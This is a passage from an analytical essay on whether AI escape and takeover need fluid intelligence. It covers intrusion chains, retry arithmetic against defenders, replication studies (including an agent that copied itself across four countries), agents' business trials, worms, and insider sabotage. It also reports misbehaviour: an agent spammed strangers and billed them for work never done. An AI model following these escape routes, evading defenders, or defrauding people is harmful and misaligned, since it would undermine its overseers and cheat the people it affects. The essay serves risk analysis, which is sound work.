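ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4 and plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of old ones. Critics of AI skepticism can reasonably object that if every test AI passes turns out not to have been the real test, no result could ever count against the claim that AI lacks intelligence. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the related possibility that the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were a temporary artifact that would disappear once models had better memory. The low scores had largely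 disappeared within two months.

ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A single test can show that a gap exists, but passing it doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere. A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a patient's heart may still examine the lungs, and that doesn't make the heart examination dishonest. New tests are likewise a sensible way to look for remaining differences between AI and people.

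New tests are less helpful to someone who uses a low score as evidence of safety. Each one measures a somewhat different ability, and the skeptical argument works only if "fluid intelligence" means the same thing in both of its premises. When the tests consisted of colored puzzles, a skeptic could say that AI systems couldn't adapt to anything unfamiliar, and that an escaping agent would need to. If AI systems do badly on ARC-AGI-4, a skeptic will be able to say only that they can't come up with fundamentally new ideas. The second premise would then have to be that loss of control requires such ideas, which is much harder to believe, since people break into computers every day using methods others invented.

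## Can familiar skills and persistence replace adaptation?

Suppose an agent tries to break into a company's network. It checks what software the company runs, looks up known flaws in that software and writes a program to exploit one of them. Once inside, it searches the first machine for stored passwords and uses them to log in to others. Each of these tasks is ordinary for a security professional, and manuals, tutorials and public code explain how to do them. Threat-modelers argue that most harmful plans likewise consist of familiar tasks, such as writing code, sending messages and paying for services. Developers train their models heavily on such tasks because customers want them done. An agent may still fail at some steps, but it can try again.

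One argument against the premise that loss of control requires fluid intelligence is that a plan can be new as a whole even though every step is familiar. A skeptic can object that fitting the steps together is a new problem each time. For example, a password that works on one machine may set off an alarm on the next, so the agent has to change its plan. Threat-modelers can answer that many whole plans are familiar too, because security teams publish step-by-step accounts of past attacks. How much adaptation is still needed depends on the plan.

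### Carlsmith's list of abilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith describes the kind of system that could take power from humanity. It has three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, strategy (in business, war or politics), hacking and persuasion.
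- Agentic planning: it makes plans to reach its objectives, using a model of how the world works, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from having power over people. It could say what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off about as well as a person could.

Carlsmith's list does not include fluid intelligence. He doesn't assume that the system can modify itself or keep learning while it works, and he doesn't require AGI. In a footnote, he complains that people who contrast AGI with "narrow" AI tend to confuse a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. Chollet makes the same distinction between intelligence and skill, and by his definition a developer could produce much of what Carlsmith lists with enough training data.

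Some items on the list might still implicitly require fluid intelligence. Hacking seems to require the least. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. About two thirds of those with a published identifier are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data, or uses memory it has already released. The Morris worm exploited a memory error to spread across the early internet in 1988. Finding another memory error in a new program is hard work, but it is what Chollet calls local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar kind.

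Persuasion also relies largely on old methods, as the blackmail experiment showed. Strategy is less clear, because a rival may deliberately do something unexpected. Outperforming the best scientists at research is the task most likely to require fluid intelligence, at least where known methods have already failed. But Carlsmith requires only "some set" of these tasks, so a system could qualify through hacking, engineering and persuasion without being a great scientist.

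Planning requires some ability to handle new situations, though perhaps not very much. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as an agentic planner. It faces new positions in almost every game, but the rules never change. Strategic awareness, which AlphaGo lacks, is more demanding because it requires understanding the real world. But a language model can get much of that understanding from its training text, since people have written a great deal about what happens to those who gain or lose power.

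Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and probably includes some systems that would not be very threatening. A system could therefore have everything on the list and still be unable to take over. He was also describing systems that could disempower nearly all humans, and a system might need less capability than that to make a lasting escape.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Even a small failure rate compounds over a long plan. If a plan has fifty steps and the agent succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes all fifty only about 7.7 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). This is one reason to think unreliable agents are harmless.

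The calculation assumes that a single failure ends the plan. If the agent can try each step up to three times, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125. Its chance of completing all 50 steps is then 0.999875⁵⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent. The extra tries raise its success rate without making it more intelligent.

Most real plans fall between these two cases. A mistyped command costs the agent a second, but a clumsy attempt to log in may alert someone who shuts it down. Let *d* be the chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt. Otherwise the agent is back where it was and tries again. If *p* is the chance that any one try works, and *q* is the chance that the agent eventually gets past the step, then

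*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*q*

because the agent either succeeds at once or fails, survives the failure and faces the same step again. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 95 percent and *d* at 10 percent, the agent passes each step 99.5 percent of the time and completes all fifty steps 77 percent of the time.

Now add one unfamiliar step, at which each try has only a 1 percent chance of working. The agent passes it 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 percent of the time, so its chance of completing the whole plan falls from 77 percent to about 7 percent. The result depends heavily on *d*:

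| Chance that a failed try ends the attempt (*d*) | Success with fifty familiar steps | Success with one unfamiliar step added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 97% | 49% |

If failures have almost no consequences, the agent can get past a step it hardly understands about half the time. But if every failure is fatal, one unfamiliar step makes an already unlikely plan almost certain to fail. Each additional unfamiliar step lowers the chance of success further. With *d* at 10 percent, a plan with three such steps succeeds only 0.06 percent of the time.

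Adaptation and persistence can therefore replace each other to some extent. If a more adaptable agent has a 20 percent chance of succeeding on each try at the single unfamiliar step, instead of 1 percent, and *d* is still 10 percent, it completes the plan 55 percent of the time. The less adaptable agent could match this only if fewer than one in a hundred of its failed tries were fatal.

Persistence doesn't help if *p* is zero, and it barely helps if *p* is small enough. A random password of 20 lowercase letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. An agent making a billion guesses a second would need hundreds of billions of years to try them all. A more intelligent agent couldn't guess the password either, but it might think of a way to reach its goal without the password.

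### Failures that repetition cannot fix

An agent can also persist by running many copies of itself. If one copy has a 7 percent chance of completing the plan, the chance that at least one of a hundred copies does so is 1 − 0.93¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. This holds only if the copies succeed or fail independently. But identical copies share the same training and blind spots, and defenders who catch one will probably start looking for others.

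Shared blind spots can greatly reduce the benefit of running more copies. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model can't do the unfamiliar step at all, so *p* is zero for every copy, and a 10 percent chance that it can sometimes do the step, with *p* at 10 percent. On average *p* is still 1 percent. But now the chance that at least one of a hundred copies succeeds is only about 10 percent, and a million copies would do no better, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of them can do the step.

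Real agents show this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, normally runs an agent on each of its software tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on about a third of these tasks, succeeded every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would be expected to fail all six runs on less than 2 percent of them.

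Retrying would therefore have raised this agent's success rate from about one half to about two thirds, and not much further. For some of the tasks it never solved, *p* may have been small rather than zero, since an agent with a 10 percent chance per try fails six times in a row more than half the time. Newer models still have this problem. GPT-5 is well over a year old, but GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on Humanity's First Exam clustered in the same way. An agent could get around some blind spots by asking another company's model for help.

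Retrying also requires the agent to recognize that it has failed. It can easily tell when a program crashes, but it might not notice that an email has made its reader slightly suspicious. If the agent misses the failure and builds the rest of its plan on it, the attempt may no longer be able to succeed, even though nobody has stopped it. The value of *d* should include such cases.

Novelty is therefore decisive when the agent has no way to find or carry out the required method, when people notice failures and can act on them, or when the agent has only one chance at a step. For example, an agent that phones a bank while imitating a customer's voice may get only one call. If the clerk asks something unexpected, the agent needs a good answer immediately, because finding a better one later won't help.

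An agent can sometimes fail where nobody will notice. If it has copied a file of scrambled passwords, it can test guesses against the file on its own machine, where wrong guesses won't alert anyone. It can also install the software its target uses and practice breaking into that copy first. This brings *d* close to zero for the difficult part of the work. Rehearsing a phone call helps less, because the agent has to imagine how the clerk would respond.

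### How long agents can keep working

The calculations treat a plan as a series of separate steps. In practice, later steps often depend on earlier ones, so a persistent agent also has to keep its work coherent over a long task. METR measures something close to this with its time horizons.

To find an agent's 50 percent time horizon, METR first records how long skilled people take to complete each task. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success to human working time, and finds the working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means the agent is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The agent usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than people do. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them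 separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on earlier attempts.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. The doubling time was about seven months when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure that month in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

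The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of up to that size, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

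The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but not the progress since March 2025, by which time the best models were already past the 30-minute mark.

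METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score the result, and nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one that asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models had improved at designing tests, too. METR rated newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those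 of a year earlier were clearly below it.

Data from inside OpenAI show a similar gap. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents perform on work for its own researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75 percent of the time at one complex kind of programming. If agents finish a little under half of such tasks, their 50 percent time horizon on this work is probably around two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

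The gap is wider still when results must be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' figures with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the same models at 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's measurements and 41 times longer than Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work was only about 12 minutes. An agent with such a short 80 percent horizon can still finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks if it also fails some short ones. That pattern again suggests blind spots, although some of the tasks may have been badly described or impossible for anyone.

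For an employer, these are good reasons to keep a person in charge. They are less reassuring when the concern is an intruder, who can often retry and can tolerate failing most of the time. Hacking is also more like METR's tasks than office work is. The agent either gains access to a machine or it doesn't, so it can check its own success. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project they are working on, and an intruder similarly knows little about a stranger's network.

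Staying hidden is different because, if no alarm sounds, the agent can't tell whether it has escaped notice or someone is quietly watching it. Winning people's trust, running a business under a false name and choosing when to act are similar, because the agent may learn of a mistake too late to correct it. A harmful plan is likely to involve both kinds of work, and METR's horizons are much stronger evidence of how well an agent can break in than of how well it can stay hidden.

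### Defenders who respond

In the calculations so far, the world stays the same no matter how often the agent tries. Skeptics can fairly object that defenders react. A company that discovers an intruder changes its passwords, disconnects machines, repairs the flaw and calls in specialists. These changes may soon turn a familiar situation into an unfamiliar one, where the agent needs the adaptability it was supposed to do without.

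Defenders can make persistence nearly useless if they respond well enough to each failure. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of passing a step, and after each failure the defenders close half of the remaining ways through. Its chance on the next try is 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on. These chances add up to less than 2 percent, even if the agent never gives up.

Defenders have to respond quickly, though. If the agent tries once a minute and nothing changes, its 1 percent chance per try gives it about a 10 percent chance of success within ten minutes and a 99 percent chance within eight hours. Defenders will usually stop it if they react within minutes, but will be too late if they don't read the logs until the next morning.

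Some defensive responses, such as changing passwords and installing patches, should be familiar to the agent because they are standard procedures described in the same manuals as the attacks. An agent shut out in one of these ways can look for another flaw or another target. But an agent trying to escape from a particular company has fewer targets to choose from, at least at first, and people who know they face an AI may improvise a response that no manual describes.

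There is good evidence that defenders are slow to repair flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reported a count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. In the ledger, 217 flaws were marked as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's own figures are higher, with 629 repaired out of 5,087 reported by November 2. On either count, maintainers had not yet fixed the great majority. An earlier VulnCheck review found that vendors and open-source projects were overwhelmed by reports.

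The unrepaired flaws matter because other AI models can search the same software. If a Claude model found a flaw, an escaping agent of similar skill might find it too, and the flaw remains a possible way in until maintainers repair it and users install the repair. Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws in total but had reported only a fraction of them, mainly because people have to check the findings first, which takes much longer than producing them.

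But some of these flaws may not be real or important. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they checked, while 3,225 of the reported findings went to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's high confirmation rate because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. It also notes that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, received five reports from Anthropic's Mythos model, and only one was a genuine security flaw. Some reports were only days old when Anthropic published its figures, so maintainers had little time to act.

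Large companies can fix flaws faster. Anthropic said in an early update on the project that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and they have an advantage because they can see and change their own code.

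Attackers also exploit only a very small share of known flaws. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck put the share attackers exploit at about 1.4 percent. That share stayed roughly the same while AI more than doubled the number of recorded flaws. Many flaws are in programs that few people use, or can be exploited only under unusual conditions, so a list of unrepaired flaws greatly overstates how many attackers could use.

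This counterpoint also has limits. If 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws are exploited, that is still 1,400, and an intruder may need only one or two. The figure also includes only detected attacks, and it reflects the choices of human criminals, who can ignore a difficult flaw when an easier one will do. An agent that can work on thousands of flaws at once might exploit some that people have ignored.

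Maintainers may take months to repair software, so familiar methods of breaking in keep working for a long time. But an administrator who knows which machine the agent is using can disconnect it in a minute, without understanding how the agent got in. Slow repairs therefore don't show that an agent could survive for long after someone notices it.

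## Could an agent with little adaptability keep itself running on its own?

An agent running on one machine lasts only until someone disconnects that machine. It would be much harder to stop if it had copies elsewhere. In 2024 METR published a threat model called "rogue replication", in which copies of a model run outside their developer's control, pay for their own computing and spread. The escape would be lasting if people could not remove the copies, or could do so only with enormous effort.

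### What the scenario requires

METR had listed the abilities involved a year earlier. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as being able to do all of these things without help:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
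- install its own model and harness on new machines, and improve itself
- recognize when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The list does not include breaking out of the developer's computers, because an agent may not need to. Someone might leak or steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and an agent built on such an "open-weight" model can start out outside its developer's control.

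METR's own definition includes adaptation, so a skeptic can fairly say that even the people modeling the threat think an agent needs some. But some changes of strategy are much harder than others. If a hosting company declines a payment card, the obvious next step is to try another. It is much harder to work out why every company has begun declining the card, and what to do about it.

How much an agent must adapt to handle each part of keeping itself running depends on what might change. Some parts are routine and work the same way every time. Others are changeable because they depend on rules and markets that shift for reasons unrelated to the agent. Others are contested, meaning that people change what they do to stop the agent.

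| Part | Type | When the agent would have to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a copy on a new machine | Routine | When the machine is set up in an unusual way |
| Renting computers | Changeable | When providers change how they check new customers |
| Earning an income | Changeable | When customers lose interest or a payment company closes the account |
| Surviving efforts to shut it down | Contested | Whenever defenders learn how it works and try something new |

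An agent can sometimes avoid a change instead of adapting to it. If one provider starts asking new customers for a video call, the agent can move to a provider that doesn't. This stops working when every provider makes the same change at once, for instance because a new law requires it.

### RepliBench

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a test of these abilities. Its 20 families of tasks covered obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and keeping access to those machines. In one task an agent had to buy computing from a cloud provider, and in another it had to pass the identity checks that financial services run on new customers.

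*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, so an agent could pass about half the time even if only 7 percent of its tries worked. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model was reliable.

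Scores rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

The results are the opposite of what we would expect if novelty were the main difficulty. Installing software is the most routine part of the scenario, while renting computers and earning money depend on what other people do. But the tasks were simplified, and a simulated bank or customer is probably much easier to deal with than a real one.

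AISI also tested each ability separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to manage that. It also cautioned that even a model with a perfect score might be unable to replicate in the real world, or might not try.

### From one machine to the next

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that combined hacking and copying. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to obtain login details, copy a model and its harness to the hacked machine, and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the copy answered a request from the researchers' system.

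The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part. The Claude models copied the weights of an open-weight Qwen model because they had no access to their own.

| Model | Gained full control of the machine | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
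| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models also improved, from no working copies with GPT-5 to a 33 percent success rate with GPT-5.4. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

The main obstacle for the Claude models came after breaking in. Opus 4 took over the machine every time but nearly always failed to get a copy running. For the open-weight models, Air and colleagues attributed most failures at the copying stage to the agent running out of working memory or a file transfer taking too long. Better software or a longer time limit could fix both problems without making the model more adaptable.

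The agents did improvise a little. In some runs they noticed that the Qwen weights were public and downloaded them from the website Hugging Face instead of copying them across. Nobody had suggested this, although it is ordinary for a programmer to do.

Air and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. Each machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy could have continued if the researchers had not stopped the experiment.

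The machines were easy targets. Each had a simple flaw, had no security software, and stored login details where an intruder could find them. The agent also knew its target's address. Outside the test, an agent would also need machines with powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main bottleneck. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* concludes from interviews with outside experts that the study looks more like an early view of how AI hacking tools are developing than like AI breaking loose. That is fair, since people told these agents to spread.

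*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it examined had conflicting results. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is, and it covers systems only up to mid-2025, before the rapid gains in Palisade's test. The review also points out that responsible researchers may never be able to get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. For replication, a fully realistic test would involve releasing a self-copying agent onto the internet, which nobody should do.

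### Can agents earn a living?

The copies also have to pay for their computing, unless they steal it. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let three leading models start five businesses each. These included a next-day document translation service and one selling printed funeral programs. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 lost money.

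In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser, email and a way to take payments. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
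| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Novelty doesn't seem to explain most of these losses, because setting up a website and buying Google ads are among the best-documented activities in business. Astra lost the least because it made little effort. Through poor judgment, or perhaps too much caution, it bought only about $65 worth of ads for each business, refused to agree to websites' terms on the businesses' behalf, and took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

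Fable came closer to running a real business. Its five businesses lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711. Many human founders also lose money in their first three days. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its ads into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4 percent as typical for businesses that people run. At the typical rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 and nearly covered the spending, assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fill. Fable's main shortcoming was therefore mediocre salesmanship.

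A skeptic could answer, with some truth, that finding something strangers will pay for is itself a novel problem, because competitors would also use any reliable method and the profit would disappear. This may explain why several businesses sold nothing. But Fable did find products that people bought, such as energy-code reports for builders, in little more than three days.

In other trials the trouble was often memory or judgment. Andon Labs put a Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it arranged the electricity and permits but later ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and, on some days, far too much bread. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text the model could see, the agent forgot placing it. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol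 Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that improved its company's app but spent most of a day looking for a way to reach customers, and gained five users and no revenue.

A rogue agent might not follow Andon Labs' rules, but dishonesty also earned nothing when Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the models sent 2,797 spam emails and earned no revenue in 72 hours. When email providers blocked one agent, Qwen 3.8, it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. This is the kind of switch that METR's definition requires. The researchers voided the invoices immediately, so it is unknown whether anyone would have paid.

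Computing costs make it even harder for an agent to support itself. Andon Labs' figures exclude these costs, but the seven agents in the Bottleneck trial used about $2,800 of computing in three days, or $400 each. A small open-weight model is cheaper to run. Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable graphics processor rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $77 to $154 for 77 hours. Fable's businesses took in an average of $140 each over that time, before any advertising costs, and a model small enough to run that cheaply would probably sell less than Fable.

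In late 2026, honest business looks like a poor way for an agent to support itself. That may change, since Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to making a profit. An agent could also avoid having to earn money by running on computers it has broken into.

### Worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Worms have spread widely without any intelligence, and they needed no money because they ran on other people's computers.

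Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Morris worm on November 2, 1988. It got into machines through flaws in common programs and by guessing weak passwords. A widely repeated estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had programmed it to copy itself one time in seven even if a machine appeared to have a copy already, so copies piled up and slowed many machines to a halt. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm, sent out fixes, and largely stopped it within days. The worm had only a few ways of getting in, and it could not find new ones when administrators closed those.

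The Conficker worm lasted far longer. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before, but millions of computers didn't have the fix yet. Each copy checked a list of 250 web addresses every day for new instructions from the worm's creators. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group got registries around the world to help block those too.

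The defenders largely kept Conficker's authors from using the infected machines, but they could not get rid of the worm. Microsoft was still finding it on about 1.7 million computers three years later, mainly on machines that nobody was looking after. People did all of the adapting on both sides. When the worm's authors stopped releasing new versions, it kept running but gained no new ways around the defences.

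Whether a worm or an AI agent spreads depends on a simple condition. Let *n* be the number of machines that a copy tries before someone removes it, and *p* the chance that it installs a working copy on each. On average, every copy then produces *n* × *p* new ones, and the population grows as long as

*n* × *p* > 1

A worm can succeed with a tiny *p* because it can try an enormous number of machines using very few resources. If it gets into one machine in 100,000, it needs to try a little over 100,000. An AI agent that succeeds 33 percent of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's test, needs just over three suitable machines per copy. At 6 percent, it needs about 17. On properly defended machines, *p* would be much lower, so the agent would need proportionally more machines.

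Defenders can reduce both numbers by repairing flaws and removing copies sooner. Adaptability helps an agent raise them again, for example by finding a new flaw when people repair the old one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a replication test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent is running. This creates a hostile environment, but an agent could learn the pattern. Human defenders are harder to deal with because they change their methods when the first ones fail.

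Defenders may be slow to start, however. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while their agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. An agent can avoid much of the defenders' response by moving on before anyone notices it.

### Why an AI agent is harder to hide than a worm

Replication is harder for today's AI agents than the worm comparison suggests. Conficker was well under a megabyte in size and could run unnoticed on an ordinary office computer. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as big, and needs two graphics processors. These are expensive, so their owners are more likely to notice if something else is using them. The transfer alone might not attract attention, though, because the AI industry routinely sends large models between machines.

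Smaller models could remove much of this difficulty. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that cheap, freely available models might be months away from spreading on their own across devices such as smart TVs, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. People rarely update such devices or check what is running on them, and similar neglect kept Conficker running.

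The evidence for Anthropic's warning about self-replicating AI is incomplete. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) struggled to complete the entire process in Anthropic's tests. In one experiment, the researchers ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments were simplified, ran the controlling model elsewhere and did not show self-replication. If the controlling model has to run elsewhere, people can stop the devices by shutting it down.

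In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) says the threat from self-replicating AI is less novel than it seems. That is true of the spreading, which computer worms have done since the 1980s. If a capable enough model could run on neglected devices, it might last there for years with very little adaptability, as the Conficker worm did on old computers.

A program can last for years without gaining much power. Conficker's creators controlled millions of machines but did little with them beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software. An AI agent could do more with the same machines because it can write new programs and correspond with people, while a worm can only carry out the instructions it came with. But to gain lasting influence from those machines, the agent would have to deal with governments and companies trying to stop it, and no worm has done that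 without people to adapt its plans.

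## How much novelty would insider, gradual and takeover scenarios demand?

The ways people could lose control of AI differ greatly in how often an AI system would face a problem that nothing had prepared it for. A rogue agent has to find its own computers and money while people try to shut it down, but an agent that works inside a company already has a computer, passwords and colleagues who answer its questions. People could also lose control through thousands of ordinary decisions by institutions, through AI research, or in an open struggle for power.

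### A trusted insider

In the insider scenario, an agent misuses access that an organization gave it for its job. People do this too. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson brought down Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, with losses of more than £800 million. The bank had put him in charge of both his trades and the office that recorded them, so he didn't have to break into anything.

An insider agent would spend most of its time on familiar tasks, such as reading files, running programs, writing code and sending messages. The harmful act may be just as familiar, since deleting a database takes the same command whether or not anyone asked for it. An insider could therefore do serious harm with almost no fluid intelligence.

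A lasting loss of control is harder to cause this way. If an agent wrecks a retailer's website, the retailer can cancel the agent's access, restore the backups and reopen. But at an AI laboratory, agents help build and test later models. An agent that quietly damaged this work could affect those models, and the laboratory might not find out until people all over the world relied on them.

The organization itself would be the least familiar thing the agent has to deal with. Its training data cover how common software works, but not what people at this company check or would find odd. An agent that has worked there for months can learn some of this if its harness keeps good notes, but it can't safely learn by trial and error, because someone who catches it misbehaving once will probably review everything else it has done. This makes *d*, the chance that a failed try ends the whole attempt,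 much higher than for an intruder guessing passwords on its own machine.

Security staff and code reviewers also control what the agent can see and do, and they can change the rules without telling it. But their systems have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, in a link to its earlier coverage, that the testers found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI was using up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live system. Human experts found these vulnerabilities by searching for them, so the exercise doesn't show that an agent with little adaptability could have found them alone.

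According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and thought the same would hold for future models within certain limits. That judgment provides little evidence about the risk from the much stronger agents that laboratories use today.

An insider can get help with unfamiliar problems more easily than an outsider. If an agent asks how an old billing system works, an employee will probably explain it, since the agent may need to know for its job. The agent then has less to work out on its own, and the employee has helped without realizing what the agent wanted the information for. Other agents in the company might help in the same way. But each question could also make someone wonder why the agent is asking.

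### Institutions that hand over decisions

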